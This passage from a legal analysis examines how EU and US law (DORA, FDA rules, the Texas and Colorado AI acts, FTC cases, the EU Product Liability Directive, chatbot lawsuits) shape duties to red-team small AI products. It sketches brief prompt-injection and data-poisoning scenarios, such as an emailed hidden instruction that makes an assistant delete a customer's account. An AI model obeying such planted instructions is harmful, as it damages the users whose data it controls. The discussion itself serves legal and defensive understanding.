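The recruiter could use compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act to satisfy Article 15 of the AI Act, but only to the extent that its declaration of conformity covered Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Even then, the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act expect the risk assessment for a high-risk AI system to include data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

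### Banks and medical devices

Financial firms in the EU have the most explicit testing duty. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires most of them to test the computer systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year, by methods that may include penetration tests. Firms that the authorities select must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally every three years. Specialists study which attackers are likely to target the firm, and a red team then imitates their attacks on the firm's live systems. Under the detailed rules of 2025, the active attack lasts at least 12 weeks.

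DORA does not mention AI models in these provisions, but an assistant that can move customers' money may well support a critical function. The red team won't necessarily attack the assistant, though, because its members imitate real criminals, who choose the easiest way in, which might be an employee's password. A bank could pass a 12-week exercise without anyone sending its assistant a hidden instruction. If the bank wants to rely on the result, it should ask for the assistant to be in scope.

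DORA is more likely to affect a small AI company through a customer. If the shop-assistant maker sold its agent to a bank to handle disputed payments, the bank might have to include the maker's systems in its test. If the service supports a critical or important function, DORA also requires the bank's contract to oblige the maker to cooperate with the test.

The United States regulates the security of connected medical devices before they reach the market. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has covered devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. An app that analyses heart recordings could qualify, however small its model. The manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the software components. It must also have processes that provide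 reasonable assurance that the device is secure.

The statute does not name any kind of test, but the FDA's guidance recommends that manufacturers submit the results of vulnerability and penetration testing, with details of who did the tests, how independent the testers were and how long the tests took. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA decides whether the device may be sold, so a manufacturer that leaves these results out has to persuade the agency with other evidence.

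The FDA has also begun to address attacks on the model itself. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices discusses data poisoning, evasion and the leaking of training data. For the heart app, an evasion test might check whether altering a recording too slightly for a cardiologist to notice can make the app classify a dangerous rhythm as normal.

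## United States law: credit for testing without a general duty to test

Outside a few regulated industries, no federal statute requires a small AI developer to adversarially test its product before selling it. Medical devices are one exception, since the FDA can keep an insecure device off the American market. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois apply only to developers of the largest models. Texas gives developers a defence if their own tests uncover a violation. Colorado passed a duty of care with a similar defence in 2024, then repealed both before they took effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company of any size that makes false claims about an AI product, so a company that advertises security needs evidence for it.

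### The Texas defence

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, created by the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in Texas, with no compute threshold and no general exemption for small firms. It places only a short list of prohibitions on private developers. They may not build a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime. They also may not build one with the sole intent of infringing constitutional rights or producing child sexual abuse images or illegal sexual deepfakes.

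Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, and only after notifying the developer in writing and waiting 60 days. If the developer fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and makes any necessary changes to its internal policies, the attorney general cannot sue. A developer that misses the deadline faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each it considers uncurable. The penalty for a continued violation is $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

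Under the defence in section 552.105(e), a defendant "may not be found liable" if it "discovers a violation of this chapter through" one of four routes. One is "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". Two others are feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred and following a state agency's guidelines. The fourth is an internal review, which counts only if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk management framework, such as the generative-AI profile from NIST, the US standards institute.

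This wording doesn't require the testing to be thorough, and it doesn't mention repairs. Read literally, it would protect a developer that found a violation through red-teaming and did nothing about it. A court might well reject that reading, since developers are expected to fix violations under the 60-day procedure. A developer that wants to rely on the defence should therefore repair the violation promptly and keep dated records of the test and the repair.

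### When a careful developer would need it

Suppose the recruiter's red team finds that its tool ranks women lower because the fine-tuning examples reflected past hiring bias. The recruiter did not intend this, and under the Texas Act a disparate impact (a worse result for one group) is not enough by itself to prove intent. The recruiter therefore probably hasn't violated the Act and doesn't need a defence. It may still be liable under ordinary employment discrimination law, where the Texas defence doesn't apply.

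The Act also bars the attorney general from collecting penalties for a system that nobody has deployed, so a developer doesn't need the defence for anything it finds before release. After release, it has the 60 days to make repairs. The developer is also not liable if someone else uses its system in a prohibited way. For example, if a hiring manager told the system to rank women lower, the violation would be the employer's.

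The defence is most useful when somebody in the company intended the violation. An engineer at the recruiter might quietly add an instruction to mark down applicants over 50 at a large customer's request, and a court could attribute the engineer's intent to the firm. If the firm's testers discovered the instruction, the defence would protect the firm from a penalty, even if the court considered the violation uncurable.

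The defence could also help with the few rules that do not depend on intent. Suppose the shop-assistant maker adds a telephone version that stores customers' voiceprints to greet them by name. An older Texas law requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing a voiceprint for a commercial purpose, and H.B. 149 treats a breach of that law as a breach of its own rules. If a tester found that the software stored voiceprints before asking for consent, the maker would have broken H.B. 149 by accident. The defence would cover penalties under H.B. 149, but not a separate claim under the older law, which allows up to $25,000 per violation.

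A developer might also worry that its test reports could be used as evidence against it. If a company knows its chatbot encourages self-harm and keeps selling it unchanged, the attorney general could argue that the company now intends that result. Without the defence, a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to test. After a consumer complains, the attorney general can also demand the company's performance metrics, known limitations and safeguards, so a test report is unlikely to stay private in an investigation.

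The Act therefore gives developers little reason to start testing, although it removes one reason not to. A developer that never tests will rarely learn of a problem, and it can hardly have intended a problem it did not know about. Because the Act's prohibitions depend on intent, they do not cover most inadvertent harm, which was among the concerns that led to the bill. According to the Texas Legislature's own analysis, witnesses had warned that AI systems might "inadvertently" compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make harmful mistakes.

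Supporters can answer that a small firm should not face a six-figure penalty for a flaw it did not know about, and that other laws already deal with discrimination and fraud. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* calls the Act business-friendly, with fewer and much narrower obligations than Colorado's 2024 law.

Texas also has a regulatory sandbox, in which the state waives certain laws for tests lasting up to 36 months. The state cannot waive the Act's own prohibitions. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* requires participants to report every quarter on performance, risk reduction and user feedback. The sandbox is useful mainly to companies that would otherwise need a licence, and neither of the invented developers seems to need one.

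### What NIST's profile offers

Under the Texas Act as worded, following NIST's profile helps a company only if its internal review discovered the violation, so compliance with the profile is not a separate defence. A company that discovers the violation through red teaming doesn't need to follow any framework.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which contains the profile, is voluntary guidance on 12 risks of generative AI, including data privacy, harmful bias and information security. Red teaming under the profile is often done in a controlled environment with the developers' help, and it covers inaccurate or discriminatory outputs as well as security weaknesses. The profile's suggested actions include red teaming for prompt injection, the weakness that most threatens the shop assistant.

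The profile distinguishes four kinds of red team. Members of the public can contribute their own experience and work best in large groups. Experts know the field in which people will use the system, such as medicine or cybersecurity. A mixed team might have experts check or improve attacks written by the public. The fourth kind combines people with generative AI, which may cost less than using people alone. NIST adds that people and AI may be better at finding different kinds of harm, so a firm that automates all its attacks could miss some.

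According to NIST, the quality of the results depends on the team's background and expertise. The recruiter therefore has reason to include someone who has hired people, since a security specialist may not notice an absurd ranking. NIST also recommends analysing the results further before an organisation bases decisions on them.

The profile doesn't set a minimum number of attacks or a maximum failure rate. It suggests about 200 actions, many of them irrelevant to a 12-person firm, so it is hard to say when a company "substantially complies". The recruiter could record which actions it took and why it left out the others. The Texas Act refers to the most recent version, so the recruiter should update this record if NIST revises the profile.

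### The duty that Colorado repealed

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) went further than Texas's Act. It required developers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Systems were high-risk if they were a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. The recruiter's tool would have qualified, even though it used a small model.

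The 2024 Act did not require red teaming, but it made it harder for developers to justify not knowing their systems' faults. A developer had to tell its customers how it had evaluated the system's performance and safeguards against discrimination before selling it. If the developer's continuing tests showed that the system had probably caused discrimination, it had to inform the attorney general and known customers within 90 days.

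A defence compensated for this by letting a developer escape liability if it discovered a violation through adversarial testing or red teaming, as NIST defines or uses those terms, and cured it. Unlike in Texas, the developer also had to comply with NIST's framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or with a recognised equivalent. The developer had to prove the defence, which applied only in actions brought by the attorney general.

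These rules covered discrimination, not security in general. A red team might have changed the names or ages on CVs, or checked whether a manager could get the tool to exclude older applicants. The duty would not have covered an applicant hiding text in a CV to reach the top of the list, unless this also disadvantaged a protected group.

Colorado first postponed the Act from February to June 2026. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the attorney general had confirmed he would not enforce it that summer. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*).

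Businesses objected to the old Act's broad risk-management duties and its impact assessments, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. "Reasonable care" was also hard to plan for, because a small company could not know in advance how much testing an attorney general would consider reasonable. When Polis signed the 2024 Act, he criticised it for regulating the results of AI systems regardless of intent. His working group drafted the replacement, which passed with broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

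The argument for the old duty is that applicants can't protect themselves from a flaw they can't see. A rejected applicant doesn't know how the tool ranked anyone else, but the developer can run the same CV through it twice, changing only the age. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but usually only takes effect after someone has been turned down for a job and managed to find out why.

### What Colorado will require from 2027

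The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that materially influences decisions in seven areas, including employment, lending, insurance and housing. This includes a tool that ranks job applicants if the ranking affects who gets an interview. The bill doesn't cover shop refunds, but it would probably cover the company that makes the shop assistant if that company added the credit feature.

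The recruiter will have to give employers a description of the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and known limitations. It must also provide instructions for monitoring and human review, notify employers of important changes and keep records for three years. Employers must tell applicants about the tool. If they reject an applicant, they must explain the tool's role within 30 days, and the applicant can ask for a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

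The new law does not require testing or give credit for red teaming. Its documentation rules refer to known limitations, while the 2024 Act also included reasonably foreseeable ones. A developer that has never looked for weaknesses therefore has fewer to disclose than one that has looked. Updates are a partial exception, because the recruiter must notify employers of any update that it knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to materially affect the tool's performance. It could hardly judge whether a change of base model is likely to have that effect without running some tests.

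| | Texas Act | Colorado's 2024 Act | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Repealed before it took effect | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| General duty of care | No | Yes, against discrimination | No |
| Credit for red teaming | Defence if it uncovers the violation | Defence if the developer also cures the violation and follows a framework | None |
| Time to cure after notice | 60 days | None guaranteed | 60 days, with exceptions |

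Only the attorney general enforces the new law's disclosure rules and consumer rights. Companies get 60 days to fix a violation only if the attorney general considers a cure possible, and those that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose this period. The cure provision expires in 2030. An article on the legal site Mondaq argues that losing the old defences matters less than it seems, because the new obligations are more clear-cut. That is fair for paperwork, since a firm knows whether it has sent a notice. But the old defences also gave firms a reason to search for discrimination, and the new law doesn't replace that incentive.

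When a covered tool leads to unlawful discrimination, SB 26-189 also divides responsibility between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault in cases under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws. The developer is liable only if the tool materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer had intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted for.

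If an employer uses the recruiter's ranking as instructed and older applicants lose interviews because of it, a court might assign 60% of the fault to the recruiter for selling a biased tool and 40% to the employer for ignoring strange results. If the employer had instead used a tool for sorting CVs by language to decide whom to dismiss, the developer would not be liable under this provision. The law doesn't list what counts as fault, but a developer that had tested for age bias and warned the employer of the results would be in a better position than one that had not.

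A contract clause that makes one company cover damages for the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions is void, with an exception that protects developers from unintended uses. Companies may still insure against this liability. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their contracts with AI suppliers immediately.

Developers can defend this division by arguing that they don't control how customers use a tool. Employers can object that they cannot inspect a model and must rely on what its developer tells them. Relative fault lets a court consider both arguments, though neither side can predict what share of the fault it will bear. The ban on indemnities stops a large employer from forcing a 12-person supplier to pay for the employer's mistakes, and stops the supplier from winning a nervous customer by promising to cover all liability.

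### False claims and the Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. A claim can be deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so an untested claim can break the law even if it later proves true.

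The FTC used the unfairness rule against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff had wrongly followed, searched or accused customers. The FTC alleged, among other failures, that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The case was about testing for ordinary accuracy, not for resistance to attacks, but it shows that the FTC can treat a failure to test as part of an unfair practice when people are harmed.

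The FTC's case against IntelliVision concerned resistance to attack. The company sold facial recognition software for products such as home security systems. It advertised very high accuracy, no racial or gender bias, and training on millions of faces, and claimed that nobody could fool the software with a photo or video of another person. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people, plus altered copies, and lacked adequate evidence for the claim about photos and videos.

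To support that claim, IntelliVision would have had to try to fool its own software, for example by holding up printed photos and playing videos in different lighting. The company's advertising had therefore made this kind of adversarial testing necessary. The settlement imposed no fine, but it prohibited claims about accuracy, bias or resistance to such tricks unless the company had first done competent and reliable testing. Breaching an FTC order can carry a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation.

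The same reasoning would apply if the shop-assistant maker advertised its agent as "immune to prompt injection". The maker would need test results to support this, and no honest test is likely to support such an absolute claim. A statement that the agent resisted 97% of attacks in a described test would be easier to defend, provided the test was realistic and the maker repeated it when the product changed. A maker that says nothing about security avoids this problem but could still face an unfairness case.

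The FTC's approach changed in 2025. In July the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC orders that unduly burden AI innovation. In December the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce detailed fake product reviews. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in 2025, had dissented in the original case, arguing that a tool isn't illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. Critics can reply that a developer is often the only one able to prevent foreseeable misuse on a large scale.

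Ferguson had voted for the IntelliVision settlement, however, and the FTC continued to pursue false claims under his leadership. In April 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general content. The FTC now seems less likely to act against a small developer for selling a capable but poorly safeguarded product, but no less likely to act over untested claims.

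### Attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could preempt the Texas and Colorado laws, or courts could strike them down. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November with language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

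President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order criticised Colorado's 2024 Act by name and directed the FTC to explain when federal rules on deception override state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful outputs. The order cannot repeal state laws, but the threat of a lawsuit can make a state less willing to enforce them.

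In June 2026 the representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the override concerns state laws on AI development. It would most obviously apply to the states' frontier AI laws. It is less clear whether it would cover Colorado's new law, which regulates hiring decisions but also sets documentation requirements for developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's view that the bill does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

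Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft in September. It would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Congress had apparently passed none of these proposals by early December 2026.

Supporters of an override argue that small companies cannot afford to follow fifty different laws. Opponents answer that states acted because Congress had not, and that an override without strong federal rules would leave people with less protection. Losing the Texas Act would make little difference to the recruiter, since the defence would disappear along with the prohibitions it applies to. A federal duty of care could matter much more if Congress applied it to a firm of 12 people.

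## How liability turns untested weaknesses into legal exposure

A developer with no legal duty to test its product can still have to pay for harm that a test would have prevented. From 9 December 2026, a new EU law makes manufacturers, including software companies, pay for certain kinds of harm that their defective products cause, even if they were careful. In the United States and Canada, an injured person usually has to show that the developer was careless or that the product's design was unsafe.

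### Software as a product

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, replaces a law from 1985. Liability under it is strict, so the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

The directive now expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, it therefore covers both invented products however customers receive them. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or presents themselves as its manufacturer by putting their name on it. A company that sells somebody else's AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable too, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.

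The developer of the recruiter's open model is exempt from liability if it supplied the model outside any commercial activity. Even then, once the recruiter has built the model into its own product, its liability for that product includes the model's flaws.

The maker of the shop assistant is also liable for flaws in the model it rents from a developer. The developer probably counts as the manufacturer of a component, in which case an injured person could claim the full amount from either company. But the developer escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the maker's product. It would have a good chance of proving this if the maker had let the assistant delete customers' accounts without any check.

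Information is not a product. In 2021, under the old law, the Court of Justice ruled that a column telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be a harder case, because its developer could call the answer information while the injured user could blame the software that generated it. The directive does not settle which of them is right.

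### Who can claim, and for what

Only individuals can claim, not companies. They can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it solely for work, and for the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. They cannot claim for purely financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy.

These limits exclude most of the harm that the two invented companies are likely to cause. If a hidden instruction makes the shop assistant pay an undeserved refund, the victim is a company that has lost only money. If the recruiter's tool wrongly ranks an applicant last, she loses the chance of a job. According to ActuIA, the bank JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent, and the directive would not help them either.

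Suppose the maker of an AI assistant sells it to a shop that prints photo books, and the assistant can close customers' accounts on request. An attacker emails the shop a hidden instruction, and the assistant deletes a customer's account containing ten years of family pictures. The customer can claim for the loss because the pictures were private data. A wedding photographer could not claim for work pictures lost in the same way. If the shop can restore the family pictures from a backup at no cost to the customer, she may have no loss to claim for.

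A single claim for lost data may be small, since it covers the cost of recovering the data, and payment for distress depends on national law. But the same flaw could erase data from thousands of accounts, and consumers can sue together. In Austria, at least 50 must join the action, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). A small company could owe far more if its companion chatbot contributed to a user's psychological illness.

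### Where the law is ready

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. By August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, bringing the number of countries that have finished to at least four (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The German rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

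Other countries will be late. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee has backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Wolf Theiss reports that the Austrian and Bulgarian governments had published drafts by late November but had not sent them to parliament.

A person normally can't enforce a directive directly against a company. If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, its courts therefore keep applying the old law, reading it in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows. Bulgaria's draft law would close this gap by applying retroactively to products that reach the market from 9 December.

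The old law also continues to apply to products on the market before that date. The shop-assistant maker could lose this protection by changing the base model, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. The change could qualify as substantial if it altered the assistant's performance in a way the maker's original risk assessment had not foreseen and also increased the risk.

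### When software is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts go by what the public at large is entitled to expect and consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product, its foreseeable use and whether it continues to learn after the sale. Testing is not part of the definition, so whether an agent is defective depends on how safe it is, regardless of how much its maker tested it.

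Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. It less clearly includes an attack, since one of the recitals refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The owner of the deleted pictures would do better to argue that the product was not secure enough. Courts must take account of safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, and according to the recitals, a vulnerability can make a product defective.

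It is an open question how much security the public may expect from an agent that reads strangers' emails. If prompt injection has no complete fix, as David C suspects, people can hardly expect an agent to resist every attempt. But they can probably expect it not to delete an account merely because an email contains an instruction to delete it. The maker could have prevented that by requiring the account owner's confirmation.

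A warning in the terms of service that the assistant may make mistakes would not protect the maker from liability, because a warning does not make an unsafe product safe. But if the maker later adds the confirmation step, that improvement does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

### Getting the evidence

The customer who lost her pictures knows very little about how it happened. Under Article 9, if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must require the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. Her facts might include the shop's message wrongly confirming that she had closed her account. The maker's evidence could include the assistant's logs, its standing instructions and any test reports. The court can take steps to protect trade secrets and can require the maker to present technical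 evidence in an understandable form.

The maker may also have to compile a new document from material it already holds, such as a list of every account the assistant closed that month, but Article 9 does not require it to run new tests. Denmark's draft rules expressly let courts order such compilations, whereas Finland's limit orders to presenting existing evidence and rule out fines (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*).

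Article 10 then provides several presumptions, which the manufacturer can rebut.

| What the court presumes | When | Available from 9 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | Yes |
| A defect | The product breaches mandatory safety rules that are meant to prevent this kind of damage | Only for rules already in application, so not for Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act |
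| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Yes |
| The causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Yes |
| A defect, the causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that what she cannot prove is likely | Yes |

The presumption for difficult cases suits the customer better than arguing that the deletion was an obvious malfunction. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes, and the maker would reply that its software only malfunctioned because someone attacked it. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of complexity, and under the presumption for difficult cases she only has to show that a defect is likely, without explaining how the model works. Her expert could set up test accounts, send the assistant 50 similar emails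 and count the deletions. If there were 20, a maker with no test results of its own would find it hard to rebut the presumption.

This presumption may be easier to obtain in some countries than in others. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) report that Finland and Sweden have left the word "excessive" out of their proposals, and they expect such differences to encourage claimants to sue in the most favourable country. The directive doesn't expressly allow countries to change this threshold, so the courts may have to decide whether they can.

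### The year before the AI Act's duties

Strict liability starts almost a year before the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, which legislators postponed to 2 December 2027. The delay matters most for systems that can injure people. The Act's high-risk list includes, for example, software that helps an emergency service decide which caller gets an ambulance first. Suppose such software misjudges a call in March 2027, the caller suffers lasting injury, and her lawyer discovers that the provider never tested how the software copes with errors or manipulation.

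In March 2027, the caller's lawyer can't argue that the provider breached Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act, because those requirements don't yet apply. If they did, the lawyer could argue that the court should presume a defect because of the breach. The caller can still use the other presumptions, and her lawyer can cite the draft European standards as a sign of what safety people may expect, though a court may give a draft standard little weight.

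Safety rules in other laws can fill part of the gap. A medical app must already comply with the EU's medical device rules, so breaching them can trigger the presumption now. The Cyber Resilience Act will not help much until its main requirements apply on 11 December 2027.

The gap could last much longer than a year for high-risk systems already on sale before December 2027, because the AI Act exempts them. Someone injured by such a system in 2029 may therefore still be unable to rely on a breach of Article 15, although someone injured by a newer competing system could.

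The interval changes little for these two companies. The shop assistant is not high-risk, so the AI Act's postponed requirements would not have helped the owner of the pictures. The recruiter's tool is high-risk, but the directive doesn't cover discrimination, its most likely harm.

### Defences, updates and attackers

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. A firm of 12 people therefore can't rely on never having heard of prompt injection, because government agencies have written about it publicly. The defence might work for an entirely new kind of attack. A test report showing no flaws would support the defence but not prove it, since a better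 tester might have found the defect.

The defence is not available everywhere. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, while Finland's draft does not include it.

Manufacturers of ordinary goods can also defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. A software company usually cannot, because it remains liable for defects caused by software or updates under its control, or by a lack of updates needed for safety. If the shop-assistant maker adopts its supplier's new model in May and the assistant becomes easier to trick, the maker is liable for the result. A test run in January would not have revealed this weakness.

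The maker also cannot reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. Under Article 13, it owes the injured person the full amount even if a third party's act contributed to the damage, and the recitals give the exploitation of a security vulnerability as an example. This applies only if the product was defective, so the maker owes nothing under the directive if the assistant was as safe as the public could expect and an exceptionally skilled attacker still got through. The injured person's own negligence, such as failing to install a security update, can also reduce the amount.

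Companies can't use contracts to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person, but they can divide the cost among themselves. For example, a small firm that supplies software as a component may get the larger manufacturer to waive its right to recover compensation from the firm. Germany and Slovakia left the rule on such waivers out of their drafts. Germany considered it unnecessary because its contract law already allows these agreements.

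An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The shop-assistant maker should keep its test records at least that long, though the AI Act does not require it to keep any.

### The harm that strict liability leaves out

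People who suffer only financial loss or discrimination must rely on contract law, discrimination law or a claim that the developer was at fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

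The idea has since returned. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about bringing the rules back. One Green member argued: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

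The comparison with an exploding charger is a little unfortunate, because a person injured by one can already claim under the Product Liability Directive. A better example is a job applicant who suspects that a ranking tool marked her down for her age and has no comparable way to obtain its test results. Opponents can answer that no court has yet applied the new directive, so nobody knows how well it works or how much more is needed.

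### Chatbot cases in Canada and the United States

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable in February 2024 for its chatbot's mistake. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him and that he could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments and held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

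An ordinary accuracy test would probably have caught the Air Canada chatbot's mistake about refunds. The airline could have asked the chatbot about each of its fare policies and compared the answers with its website. It gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the tribunal had no evidence of care to weigh. The decision does not bind other courts, but a shop's AI assistant could easily make the same mistake. The customer would probably sue the shop, which might then try to recover its losses from the assistant's developer.

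In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because Walters had not shown negligence. OpenAI could point to its work on reducing errors and its warnings to users, while Walters had no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. A small developer that has only the warnings may not fare as well.

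In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or whether the company should have tested it more.

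Testing is more central in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed in California in August 2025 after their son's suicide. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for its GPT-4o model into a week to launch before a competitor. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and argues that he used ChatGPT in ways its terms prohibit. Also in August 2025, the company acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Tests that use only single questions would miss this weakness, so a claimant can fault a developer for poorly designed tests as well as for not testing.

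None of these cases involved hidden instructions or an outside attacker, so they are weak guides to what a court would do about the shop assistant. A claimant would also have to prove that a reasonable test would have found the weakness and that the developer would then have repaired it. American courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, with exceptions such as claims over some misleading statements, so a shop that had paid undeserved refunds would have to rely mainly on its contract with the maker.

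### Weighing the cost of a test

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a simple way to decide whether someone had been careless, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

cost of the precaution < reduction in probability × size of the loss

Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance of losing €5,000,000, which is an expected loss of €100,000. An adversarial test and the repairs that follow would cost €40,000 and reduce the chance to 1%. Skipping the test would be careless, because it would cut the expected loss by €50,000, more than the test and repairs cost.

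The formula also shows when a developer can stop testing. A second round that cost another €40,000 and halved the remaining risk would save only €25,000, so the developer could reasonably decline it. But the result depends heavily on the estimates. If the original risk were 1.5% instead of 2%, the first test would save €37,500, less than it cost. Few small developers can tell a risk of 1.5% from one of 2%, particularly when attackers keep changing their methods.

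The calculation also treats a death as a sum of money, gives the same result whether the developer or a stranger bears the loss, and leaves out fairness to people who never chose the risk. One test may reduce several risks at once, which makes it worth more than the formula indicates. Courts often don't calculate at all, and juries usually consider what a reasonably careful company would have done.

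A small firm may also have a financial reason not to test. If the developer has assets of only €300,000, it cannot lose more than that, however large the damage. A test that halves a 2% chance of losing €300,000 saves the firm €3,000 on average, which is far less than the test costs, although the test is still worthwhile for society. Liability alone therefore gives a small firm too little reason to prevent a very large loss, unless a customer or insurer insists on a test.

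Under the EU directive's strict liability, a developer is liable for a defective product even if it sensibly declined the second test. The formula can only help the developer decide whether the test is worth buying.

### Whether test records help or harm the developer

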